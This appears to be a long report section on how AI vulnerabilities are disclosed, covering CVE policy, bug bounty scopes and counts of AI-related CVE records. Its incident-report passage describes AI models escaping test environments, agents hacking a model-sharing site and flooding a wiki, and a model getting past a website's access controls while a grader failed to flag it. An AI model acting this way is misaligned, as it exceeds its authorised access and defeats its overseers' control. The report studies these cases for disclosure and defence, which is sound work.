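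Under the 2024 version of the rules, a CNA that documents in advance that it will not assign an ID counts as having refused, which sends the case to a Root. A finder who has already published could therefore get around OpenAI's policy by citing it as the refusal. The Root might well agree with OpenAI, for the reasons in the previous section, but someone outside the company would have looked at the case.

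### Flaws in hosted services

Until 2024, Microsoft handled most cloud flaws much as OpenAI handles them now. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) explains that a 2019 change to the CVE rules allowed IDs for cloud vulnerabilities that customers or other companies had to act on. Microsoft therefore reserved CVE IDs for cases where it wanted someone to act. Other messages could go to customers through Azure Service Health, its cloud platform's notification system.

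The security company Tenable reported flaws in Azure in 2022, and a public argument followed. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaws and customers didn't need to do anything, according to The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*. That answer is enough for customers who only want to know what to install, but those who want to know whether someone read their files before the fix still need to hear about the flaw.

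Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024 and began issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws that it fixes itself. Its announcement, *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cites the significant-harm test in the new CVE rules. Some customers did not want to spend time on records that required no action from them, so Microsoft added a column to its online security guide that lets them filter out those records.

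The practice has continued. Security Point Break (2026) reported eight such CVEs in May 2026, all in services that Microsoft runs. Microsoft had fixed them all, and nobody had published attack code or reported an attack. Similar disclosure can cover machine-learning services. Ten days before the 2024 announcement, Microsoft (2024) described in a blog post how it had fixed several flaws that outside security firms found in Azure Machine Learning, a service for building and running models. But these were ordinary flaws in how the service handled web requests, and the 2024 commitment covers only critical vulnerabilities.

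Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) gives its scope as the software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. Including services does not necessarily make this broader than OpenAI's policy, since OpenAI also describes itself as a CNA for its products and services but generally declines to reserve IDs for problems on its servers. A scope determines which CNA first decides whether to assign an ID, but does not commit that CNA to publishing anything. Outsiders will learn how Anthropic treats its hosted models from any records it issues for them.

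### When a hosted model changes overnight

Suppose the maker of the car-park model ran it on its own servers, and each car park sent in a photograph and got back a label. A tester reports the printed pattern that makes the model label trucks as cars. That night the maker retrains the model or adds a filter that rejects photographs containing the pattern. Because the car parks have nothing to install and the service keeps the same name and address, the maker sees no reason to write an advisory.

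The next day the tester tries the pattern again and gets the label "truck". The maker may have retrained the model, or it may have blocked only this pattern, in which case a slightly different one could still work. The model may also have happened to give the right answer this time. The tester can't tell from outside which of these happened. The car park operators never learn that trucks had been able to get in for months, so none of them checks the old photographs.

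Hosted software has some of the same problems, but a repaired line of code normally stays repaired. A model can lose a repair when its maker retrains it for an unrelated purpose, such as recognising a new make of van. Nobody will think to test for the original pattern again if it was never recorded. Some companies sell access to dated versions of a model that they don't retrain, which helps, but they can still change the filters around the model without changing its date.

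A lack of version numbers need not prevent a developer from publishing an advisory. The CVE Program's AI group had no solution to this problem in 2024, but the program's rules from that year let a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) identify an affected product by dates. A developer could state that its service was vulnerable until the date it was retrained, provided the developer tracked its own changes and wanted to publish.

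### Warnings that make the risk the user's

A developer can also keep a weakness out of its advisories by warning users about it in advance. The developers of the big frameworks do this for model files. TensorFlow's security policy describes models as programs and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. PyTorch's maintainers give similar advice and recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment where a malicious program can do little damage. They also warn that PyTorch's features for spreading work over several machines are not for untrusted networks. The maintainers of vLLM, a popular model-serving program, tell users who run it on several machines to connect them over an isolated network, because the traffic between them is insecure by default.

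These warnings affect whether the framework's developers publish an advisory for the contractor's first weakness, the loader that runs any code in a model file. If they had promised that loading was safe, they would publish one. If they had said that a model is a program, they can reply that the loader worked as documented and that the contractor should not have opened a stranger's file, even though the file does the same damage. The developers' promises therefore determine what counts as a vulnerability, so a bug in a loading mode they recommend as safe would still count.

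The developers' position is reasonable about the code. Some model formats can contain instructions as well as numbers, and a framework that refused to run the instructions could not run the model. But the advice assumes that users can tell which models to trust. People often download models from public sites, and many of them probably think of a model as data rather than a program. A sandbox also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the model does its harm by returning a wrong label as normal output.

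No one is clearly responsible for writing an advisory about poisoned weights. The framework's developers can say that they did not make the model, and the person who uploaded it may be the attacker. The site that hosts the file may delete it without publishing an advisory, and the user has no product of their own to write one about.

CVE-2026-35022 concerned an option that runs Claude Code without the usual user interaction. The CNA that had assigned the ID later rejected it because, according to Vulners, a search service for vulnerability records, Anthropic's built-in help text documents the behaviour and warns people to use the option only in directories they trust. The rejection is consistent with the CVE rules, which generally exclude documented risks that a user has chosen to take. The reason is public because a CNA must explain why it rejects a published record. If a developer cites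 the manual and turns down a report before anybody assigns an ID, there is no record to reject and so no public explanation.

### System cards and incident reports

Developers publish findings about model behaviour mostly in documents that vulnerability databases don't collect. One such document is the system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks that a developer typically publishes when it releases the model. It often includes results from jailbreak and prompt injection tests, usually as success rates. A customer who reads that injected instructions worked in 2 of 100 attempts learns roughly how far to trust the model with email, but not which attempts worked or whether the developer has since blocked them. The card also describes the model as it was at release, so it is a poor guide to a hosted model that has changed many times since.

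Incident reports give more detail about single cases. In July 2026, Anthropic published a report on three times a Claude model got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed real systems. Anthropic lists the report on its *Security* page. OpenAI started its own page after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that same month.

OpenAI did not at first publish everything it knew. In early September, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The group had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure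 rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The framework came out less than two weeks later, along with six new incidents and a process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 26 September OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). By mid-October the page had 19 incidents. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later.

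One of these reports concerns an internal OpenAI model that downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website. After the site blocked its first request, the model got past the access controls. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical, but it continued. A second model that OpenAI used to grade the work did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved the grading and extended its monitoring.

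OpenAI's account says far more about how a model came to misbehave than an advisory normally would, and it could help other developers who use one model to grade another. It is less useful to outsiders who want to check a system, because OpenAI did not name the website and the model was internal, so customers could not look it up.

Forlini describes all 19 incidents as misalignment, in which a model ignores its instructions or does things its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. This can happen without an outside attack. Attacks that fool a model with an altered picture or plant a backdoor in it involve a different kind of weakness, and OpenAI's reporting page does not yet contain an example.

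### Reports that only authorities see

Developers also have to report some problems to governments, but the public may never see those reports. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well, so a provider might not have to report such an incident.

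The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products, including ordinary software and devices that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

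The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and what they can do about it. This duty is stronger than anything in the CVE rules, but telling users is not the same as publishing. ENISA can add a vulnerability to the EU's public database once there is a fix or workaround, but only if the vulnerability is already publicly known and the manufacturer agrees.

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not the code contains an error. A manufacturer of vehicle-recognition cameras might therefore have to report that criminals were using a painted pattern to evade them. It would not have to report the pattern if only a researcher had tried it, because the reporting duty begins with evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness. Hosted services fall under the act mainly when a product needs them to work, so the act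 would probably cover the manufacturer's model if a camera sends its pictures there, but probably not a chatbot that people use only through a website.

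## What bug bounty and disclosure policies invite

A researcher who finds the painted pattern before any criminal uses it can still report it voluntarily, provided the manufacturer accepts such reports. Developers state what they accept in their bug bounties and disclosure policies. The wording matters more for models than for ordinary software. Almost any developer will want to hear about a buffer overflow, even if the policy doesn't mention it, but a researcher who has fooled a classifier may have only the published scope as evidence that the developer wants a report.

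### A survey of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. The sample comes from lists that Gartner, a market-research firm, publishes for buyers. It spans nine product categories, including model providers, coding assistants, chatbot platforms, and data science and machine learning platforms, but excludes companies that only put a chatbot on their website or sell advice. Because Gartner lists commercial products, the sample covers well-known companies well but probably contains few of the open-source projects that maintain frameworks and serving software.

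For each company, the researchers searched bounty platforms, the web, and security.txt files, which list where to send reports. They found no channel for 96 companies (36%), about a quarter of which had a web page about security but no address for reports. Another 21 gave an address and little else. Around 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 40% ran a bounty. Ten companies ran private programmes whose scope only invited finders could read.

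The researchers then searched their 168 documents for terms from published AI glossaries. Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme, such as whether a passage named an accepted attack or gave a reason for refusing one. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Piao sorted the rest alone.

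Nearly half of the model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no disclosure channel. Of the data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had none. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. That may be true, but customers use them to build classifiers and forecasting models, which are natural targets for evasion and poisoning. Someone who finds such a weakness in one of these products will often have no channel for reporting it.

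Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into proactive, silent and restrictive profiles. Nine of the 46 proactive vendors, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Mozilla, explain which AI reports they want and often supply examples or testing guides. Another 29, such as Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA, add AI products or the names of attacks to an existing list. The other eight accept AI reports through a separate channel that pays nothing. OpenAI was in this last group in August 2025, when the data end, but it has since opened a paid programme.

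The 115 silent vendors have a policy or an address but don't mention AI. Of these, 49 use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose report forms let a finder choose an AI weakness from a menu even though the company has never said whether it wants such reports. A silent vendor may still fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention AI in its policy, but it has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through the assistant and published an advisory about it.

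The restrictive profile makes the industry look more hostile than it is, because only seven of its 103 vendors explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no disclosure channel, which doesn't mean they have taken a position on AI. The profiles also don't quite match the other figures. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but only 48 companies are said to mention AI vulnerabilities.

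### What the policies list

Piao and colleagues found 94 places where a company put a type of AI weakness in scope and 46 where a company put one out of scope. The table gives the counts for the types most relevant to security.

| Type of weakness | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
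| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 |
| Inference about training data | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept reports of weaknesses that they describe by their effect, such as one customer reading another's data. They are less consistent about accepting weaknesses that they describe by the attack on the model, and they mostly refuse reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations. They readily accept reports of model extraction, probably partly out of self-interest, because the stolen model belongs to them.

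Piao and colleagues' counts are too small to show whether companies are more open to reports of poisoning than to reports of adversarial examples, though the contrast between poisoning and jailbreaks is probably real. The 80% acceptance rate for adversarial examples comes from four of five mentions, and it would fall to 60% if one of those four companies changed its mind. Treating the five as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to over 99%. For poisoning, with six out of seven, the interval starts at about 42%. For jailbreaks, with three out of eleven, it runs from 6% to 61%.

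Few of the 264 companies mention these attacks at all. At most four explicitly invite reports of adversarial examples, and at most six invite reports of poisoning. Others may accept such reports under a general security clause, as Cursor did with prompt injection, but a finder can't know that in advance.

An invitation also doesn't guarantee reports. To prove that outsiders can poison a commercial model, a finder might have to plant bad data and wait for the company to train on it, which could harm the product and its users. Many companies forbid such testing. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote prohibits any action that could harm the company's language-model systems. A finder could instead train and poison a small copy, but the company could reply that its own data checks would have caught the attack. Piao and colleagues studied policies rather than submissions, so they have no figures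 for how many reports of each type companies received, paid for or published.

### Policies, incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with reported AI incidents and academic research. They started with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports, and kept 320 that involved vendors with AI policies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, and misinformation 15%, but only about 5% of all vendors accept reports about such content. Security weaknesses and a lack of capability or robustness together made up 29%. The researchers reviewed 359 papers from four security conferences held between 2020 and 2024 and kept 260 about attacks on AI. More than half of those 260 dealt with adversarial examples, poisoning or model extraction.

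The policies therefore resemble the research more than the incidents. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples, which account for less than a tenth of the incidents. This doesn't show that the companies have the wrong priorities, because the incident record is biased. Journalists notice when a chatbot insults someone, but a successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary error, and the attacker has good reason to keep quiet. The papers are biased too, since security conferences favour technical attacks. Piao and colleagues acknowledge both biases.

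The evidence on timing is stronger. Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample clearly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The earliest mention of AI in any of the policies was a refusal by Tripadvisor in December 2018. Piao and colleagues date the first acceptance of prompt injection to 2020, at the software company Asana. That seems too early, because people only began using the term for attacks on language models in 2022. The date may be wrong, or Asana may have meant something else. About 70% of the AI mentions in policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers.

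### Scope, proof and price

By August 2025, 33 bug bounty programs in the Edinburgh sample had published their rewards for AI weaknesses. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine usually paid more for AI weaknesses, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI weakness than for the worst ordinary flaw.

OpenAI's two bug bounty programmes offer very different rewards. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, covers problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of proprietary information, and ways of evading account restrictions. The top reward at launch was $7,500, according to Quinn in the technology news site Digit. OpenAI raised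 its rewards for ordinary security flaws in November 2026, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn a base bounty of $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026).

A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's safety programme. This makes triage much easier, because an analyst who tries an attack with a 50% success rate five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. But the threshold also excludes some less reliable attacks that would still be very useful to criminals. Someone who sends the same malicious email to 20 people, with a 10% chance of hijacking each person's assistant, has about an 88% chance of hijacking at least one, assuming that the attempts are independent.

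OpenAI doesn't list evasion or poisoning in this programme. It may pay for an unlisted flaw if the flaw leads directly to user harm and discrete steps would fix it. A poisoned training set might meet the second condition, because OpenAI could remove the bad examples and retrain, but an adversarial image probably wouldn't.

Google has changed its approach since it first published criteria for AI reports (Google, 2023). Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered attacks that reliably made a model misclassify inputs if the model served as a security control. The rules covered backdoors and manipulated training data only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. A filter that attackers could train to let malware through would have been a borderline case, since the filter's failure does not by itself change anything in the victim's account.

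In October 2025, Google moved AI reports to a separate programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the attacks the programme covers, which include changing a victim's data, leaking sensitive information and extracting a model's parameters. The highest base reward is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Multipliers can raise it to $30,000. Google pays up to $5,000 for reports of ways to steal a model, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

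Google excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks from the new programme. The exclusion seems to cover prompt injections only when they do no more than alter what the model writes. A hidden instruction that makes Gemini delete a victim's files is also a prompt injection, but Google pays for it because it changes the victim's data.

The change may have been worse for evasion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google limits the programme to problems in which a language model or other generative AI is integral, so a classifier that screens uploaded pictures may not qualify. Neither outlet mentions evasion or poisoning among the accepted attacks, though Google's list is not exhaustive.

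Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, from 2023, adds AI weaknesses to the scale that the company's engineers use to judge reports. One new type is input perturbation, Microsoft's term for evasion. A finder must show that a clear change to a valid input consistently produces a wrong output and has a demonstrable effect on security, so a collection of wrong answers is not enough.

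If Microsoft had made the car-park model, the printed pattern would have a good chance of meeting these conditions. The tester could photograph the same truck with and without the pattern and show that the barrier opens only when the pattern is there. Photos of trucks that the model happens to mislabel would not be enough. Microsoft rates a weakness as more severe if the model's output affects other users, and it does not accept one that affects only the attacker.

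Microsoft counts poisoning only if it has an effect on the finished model that would not exist without the attack. A backdoor counts if it survives training and responds to its trigger. Microsoft treats the theft or alteration of stored weights as ordinary information disclosure or tampering, so a break-in at a file server would go through the usual process even if the attacker meant to poison the model.

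Anthropic has concentrated on jailbreaks, which most other companies exclude. In 2024 it began paying selected outsiders up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025. Piao and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as actively seeking reports on model safety.

The bounty platform huntr covers open-source machine-learning software. Protect AI, a security company, took it over in 2023 and focused it on frameworks, libraries and the files people use to share models. It is the natural place to report the framework's unsafe model loader. In 2025, huntr was offering a few thousand dollars for such flaws, far less than OpenAI or Google pays for serious flaws in its own products. Developers of open-source libraries often can't afford to pay finders anything, so even modest payments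 from a third party may make a difference.

Mozilla's 0DIN also pays for weaknesses in other people's products, but it covers the models themselves. Mozilla opened it in 2024 with rewards of up to $15,000 and accepted jailbreaks and prompt injections against chatbots from several companies. 0DIN can therefore pay for reports about model behaviour that a developer's own programme may put out of scope. However, it cannot make the developer change anything.

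| Programme | Main scope | Proof | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 2026 | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions | Prompt injection must work at least half the time | $7,500 |
| Google's AI programme, 2025 | Harm to users and theft of models through generative AI | Finder must verify the attack and state the threat | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Microsoft's AI classification, 2023 | Evasion, poisoning, injected commands, inference about data or models | Demonstrable impact on someone other than the attacker | Sets severity, not prices |
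| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks | One method that works across many forbidden questions | $25,000 |
| huntr, 2025 | Open-source machine-learning software and model files | A working attack | A few thousand dollars for model-file flaws |
| 0DIN, 2024 | Jailbreaks and prompt injections in other companies' models | An attack that staff can reproduce | $15,000 |

### Why companies leave out model behaviour

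When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it said model safety issues fit badly because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It added that investigating them takes a lot of specialist research. This is a fair description of most model-level weaknesses. A bounty case normally ends when an engineer changes some code and the finder confirms that the attack no longer works, but a jailbreak report may never reach that point.

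Companies already pay for reports of problems that have no discrete fix. Google runs a bounty for what it calls abuse risks, in which someone misuses a feature that works as designed. One of its examples is a way to change a business's rating on Google Maps by posting many fake reviews that Google's systems don't detect. Google can't patch out the ability to write reviews, and it says that features like these need protection against misuse at scale. The same could be said of a classifier that people can fool with a pattern. If Google can judge and reward reports of a new way to fake reviews, the lack of a patch is not a sufficient reason to refuse reports of evasion attacks.

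Another common reason for excluding an attack is that it affects only the attacker's own session. Google gives this reason for excluding jailbreaks, and it is convincing when someone gets a chatbot to be rude. It is much less convincing when the answer would help the user make a biological weapon, because the victims would be other people. OpenAI seems to agree, since it pays for such jailbreaks in private programmes while excluding them from its public one. The argument mostly fails for evasion, because someone who submits a doctored picture to a filter in their own session is trying to get it past the filter to other people.

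Companies also worry about endless variants of the same attack. Google thinks a complete defence against jailbreaks may be infeasible, and if every blocked prompt can be reworded in a hundred ways, a company could pay for the same weakness a hundred times. Bounty rules can limit this cost. Google's panel may give a single reward for several closely related reports. A company can also ask for something rarer than a single bad answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to defeat all five questions in a biology challenge. Asking for a rarer result suits jailbreaks better than evasion, because an evasion attacker may need only a pattern that fools one model in one setting.

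Some of the reasons vendors give for excluding AI issues concern evidence. In the Edinburgh sample, eight vendors excluded issues without demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five objected that finders could not reproduce the behaviour reliably. These are sensible conditions for paying a bounty, but they do not justify excluding a whole class of attack. Microsoft requires both consistency and impact and still accepts evasion attacks.

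Piao and colleagues are more critical of the claim that model weaknesses can't be fixed. They point out that a company making this claim is admitting that it sells a product it can never fully repair. They compare this with the early software industry, which shipped insecure products and promised to improve them later. They also offer a good analogy in the companies' defense. Nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter, so a company may reasonably say that harmful text is not a security flaw in the program that helped write it.

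The analogy supports excluding rude or false output, but not excluding evasion and poisoning, where the attacker makes the product fail at the job its customers bought it for. Piao and colleagues argue that a company should pay to fix a leak of user data whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt. By the same reasoning, a company that pays for reports of a way around its login page should also pay for reports of a reliable way around its face recognition.

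### Which reports end in a CVE record

Paying a bounty and issuing a CVE record are separate decisions, often made by different people. Bounties for open-source software are the most likely to lead to both, because users have to install the fix. Protect AI has assigned CVE IDs as a CNA, so a finder who reported a flaw through huntr could receive a payment and an ID through the same platform. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped taking reports about product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program in October 2026.

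Whether a report to OpenAI leads to a public record depends heavily on which team handles it, and OpenAI may move a submission between its safety and security programmes. The company assigns CVE IDs only for technical vulnerabilities. If an injected instruction exposes a faulty permission check in a program that users install, the security team could fix the check and publish a record. If OpenAI instead treats the problem as the model's failure to ignore the instruction, the safety programme may pay the finder without publishing anything.

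OpenAI's biology programme is private by design. It now takes applications on a rolling basis, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The secrecy is reasonable because a published jailbreak could help someone do serious harm before OpenAI blocks it. But OpenAI could publish the date, the model affected and whether the defence now works without revealing the prompt, much as software developers often describe a flaw without releasing the attack code.

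Google's AI programme mostly covers hosted products, so many valid reports probably end with a fix and a payment. Google said in October 2025 that finders had earned more than $430,000 for AI-related reports over about two years. Across all its bounties, it paid nearly $12 million in 2024 and, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, over $17 million in 2025. The AI payments show that Google received useful reports, but outsiders can't tell from the total how many, if any, concerned evasion or poisoning.

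Microsoft has promised public records only for critical cloud flaws, so it would not have to publish one for a flaw that lets attackers fool a classifier if it rated that flaw one level below critical. Reports to Mozilla's 0DIN bug bounty program can become public without CVE IDs, because Mozilla publishes its own notices about weaknesses in other companies' models.

Of the contractor's four weaknesses, the one in the loader would be the easiest for the tester to sell to these programmes. The serving software's developers could answer a report about the missing password by pointing to their manual. Microsoft and Google consider only attacks on their own products, so neither would pay for the painted truck or the yellow square, and 0DIN deals with chatbots from well-known companies. The contractor could run its own bounty, but only people with access to the labelling system could take part,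 and the customer would almost certainly make them sign a non-disclosure agreement first.

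## How many records exist and what limits their number

Few CVE records concern AI, and most of those that do describe ordinary software flaws. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups. About 1.05% (roughly 1,340 records) described traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, which includes the frameworks, libraries and other parts that people use to build AI systems. Another 0.52% (roughly 670) involved adversarial AI, or attacks aimed at a model. The remaining records had nothing to do with AI, which leaves about 2,010 that did.

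The data probably stop in early 2025. Counting from January 2021, the monthly totals that Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) takes from the CVE Program's files reach 128,000 around April 2025. If so, adversarial records would average about 150 a year, though Maugeri saw more effort to disclose them from 2024 onwards.

### Errors in automated labels

Maugeri built a group of AI agents to read and label 128,000 records, since few people would read that many by hand. The agents follow an actor-critic pattern, in which one proposes a label and another checks it. This should catch careless mistakes, but two agents that run on similar language models may misinterpret a record in the same way.

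Because these categories are so rare, even a small error rate matters. If the agents wrongly tagged 1 in 200 of the non-AI records as adversarial, they would add about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole adversarial group contains. The real error rate could be much lower, and the agents will also miss some relevant records. CVE descriptions are often only a sentence or two long, and the description of a flaw in an obscure library may omit that people use the library to run models. Maugeri recommends that future studies also use the full advisories and the weakness types linked to each record.

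The agents then matched the adversarial records to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to *Securing AI Systems* (2025), NIST divides attacks first by whether the target is a predictive or a generative system, and then by the attacker's aim, such as breaching privacy or disrupting the service. The same attack can appear in several places, and model poisoning has three identifiers. A short description of a poisoned model gives an agent little basis for choosing among them, so the counts for single categories are probably less reliable than the total.

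Maugeri found some of NIST's categories underrepresented and called for more research and more detailed reports on them. A category may be nearly empty because few people can carry out that kind of attack, because finders publish papers about it without reporting it to anyone, or because CNAs turn the reports down. The CVE list alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, because it contains only accepted reports.

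The 670 adversarial records also include weaknesses outside the model. A prompt injection that makes a coding assistant run a stranger's commands would probably count as adversarial, even if the maker fixed it by tightening the assistant's permissions. NIST's taxonomy includes supply-chain attacks too, which blurs the line between Maugeri's two AI groups. If the labels are roughly right, the model itself was probably at fault in well under 670 records.

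### How one framework came to dominate

An earlier study, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), covers only frameworks and related libraries. It includes 3,049 vulnerabilities collected from five open-source projects up to 10 January 2023: 2,154 in TensorFlow, 563 in the image-processing library OpenCV, 217 in PyTorch, 70 in Caffe and 45 in Keras.

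Lai and colleagues found 443 official CVEs for the five projects and took the rest of their 3,049 vulnerabilities from code changes on GitHub, so at least 2,600 had no CVE ID. They searched for changes whose descriptions contained terms such as "overflow" or "crash", kept those that the developers had accepted, and examined the results by hand. Some of these changes may have fixed ordinary bugs, since a crash is a security problem only if an attacker can cause it. But the developers probably also fixed many real vulnerabilities without announcing them.

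The search terms mostly concern familiar programming mistakes: reading or writing outside the allotted memory, dividing by zero, following an invalid pointer, and failing to check input. Lai and colleagues also searched for "poison", but they counted a case only if a code patch had fixed it, and poisoned training data seldom leads to such a patch. The terms did not include "evasion" or "adversarial". The study was therefore very unlikely to find model-level weaknesses, and its large total doesn't show how common they are.

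TensorFlow's lead doesn't mean it was the least secure of the five. It had about one and a half times as much code as PyTorch but ten times as many vulnerabilities. It was also the only project with its own official security advisories, and Lai and colleagues tested and refined their search terms on those advisories, which may have made the search better at finding TensorFlow's flaws. The official records are even more lopsided. TensorFlow's count in the NVD went from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023, about 92% of the 443 CVEs for all five projects.

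Automated testing can produce jumps like this. Lai and colleagues mention IvySyn, a tool that finds a framework's kernels, the low-level functions that do its arithmetic. It fuzzes each kernel, which means feeding it many altered inputs of the correct type to see which ones make it fail. It then writes code that passes the harmful input to the kernel from outside, to show developers that a user of the framework could trigger the failure.

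One team with a tool that finds crashes could account for most of a year's records. If a team had reported 40 crashes in TensorFlow in 2020 and each had received an ID, those reports would have more than doubled that year's total of 34. If the team had moved on to another framework the next year, the number of new TensorFlow records would have fallen even though the software was no safer.

A change in record-keeping can have the same effect. Epoch AI notes that Linux became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning IDs to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had copied into older versions. By contrast, when reports on GitHub quadrupled in early 2026, no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of them, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). But AI records are such a small share of the total that someone who filed 3% of all reports could in principle have filed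 most of the ones about AI.

### What counts as an AI vulnerability

Security companies' counts of AI vulnerabilities differ by a factor of several hundred. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, written for Trend Micro by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up 34.6% from the year before, which implies about 1,580 in 2024. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counts four in 2024, all of them prompt injections. It covers only vulnerabilities in AI frameworks and their implementations, and leaves out secondary tools such as WordPress plugins that use AI. Even so, four seems too few, because a search for flaws in frameworks should also return some memory errors and unsafe loaders.

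The security company Expel counted more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 AI vendors. Counting by vendor is easy to repeat, but it may include flaws unrelated to any model, such as a bug in a vendor's billing page.

| Who counted | What the count includes | Period | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | Anything related to AI, including agents | 2025 | 2,130 |
| Maugeri | AI supply chain and adversarial AI | 2021 to part of 2025 | About 2,010 |
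| Expel | CVEs from 50 AI vendors | All years tracked | More than 1,250 |
| Maugeri | Adversarial AI only | 2021 to part of 2025 | About 670 |
| Lai and colleagues | Official CVEs for five open-source projects | Up to January 2023 | 443 |
| Fluency Security | Frameworks and their implementations | 2024 | 4 |

Counting model-level weaknesses would require deciding, for each record, whether the attack would still have worked if all the code had been correct. None of these counts is based on that test. A company can accurately quote the first row to show that AI is dangerous or the last row to reassure its customers.

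### More findings than people can check

The number of records also depends on how many reports people can process, and the volume of reports heavily strained that capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's monthly totals rose from 4,275 records in January to 17,223 in November. By 5 December the year's total was about 109,000, up from 48,000 in all of 2025. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) gave a forecast in June that the year's total passed in September.

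Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI searches. Help Net Security notes that GitHub and VulnCheck had also been adding old vulnerabilities to their catalogues, which inflates the totals. More organisations have also become CNAs and now record flaws that might previously have gone undocumented.

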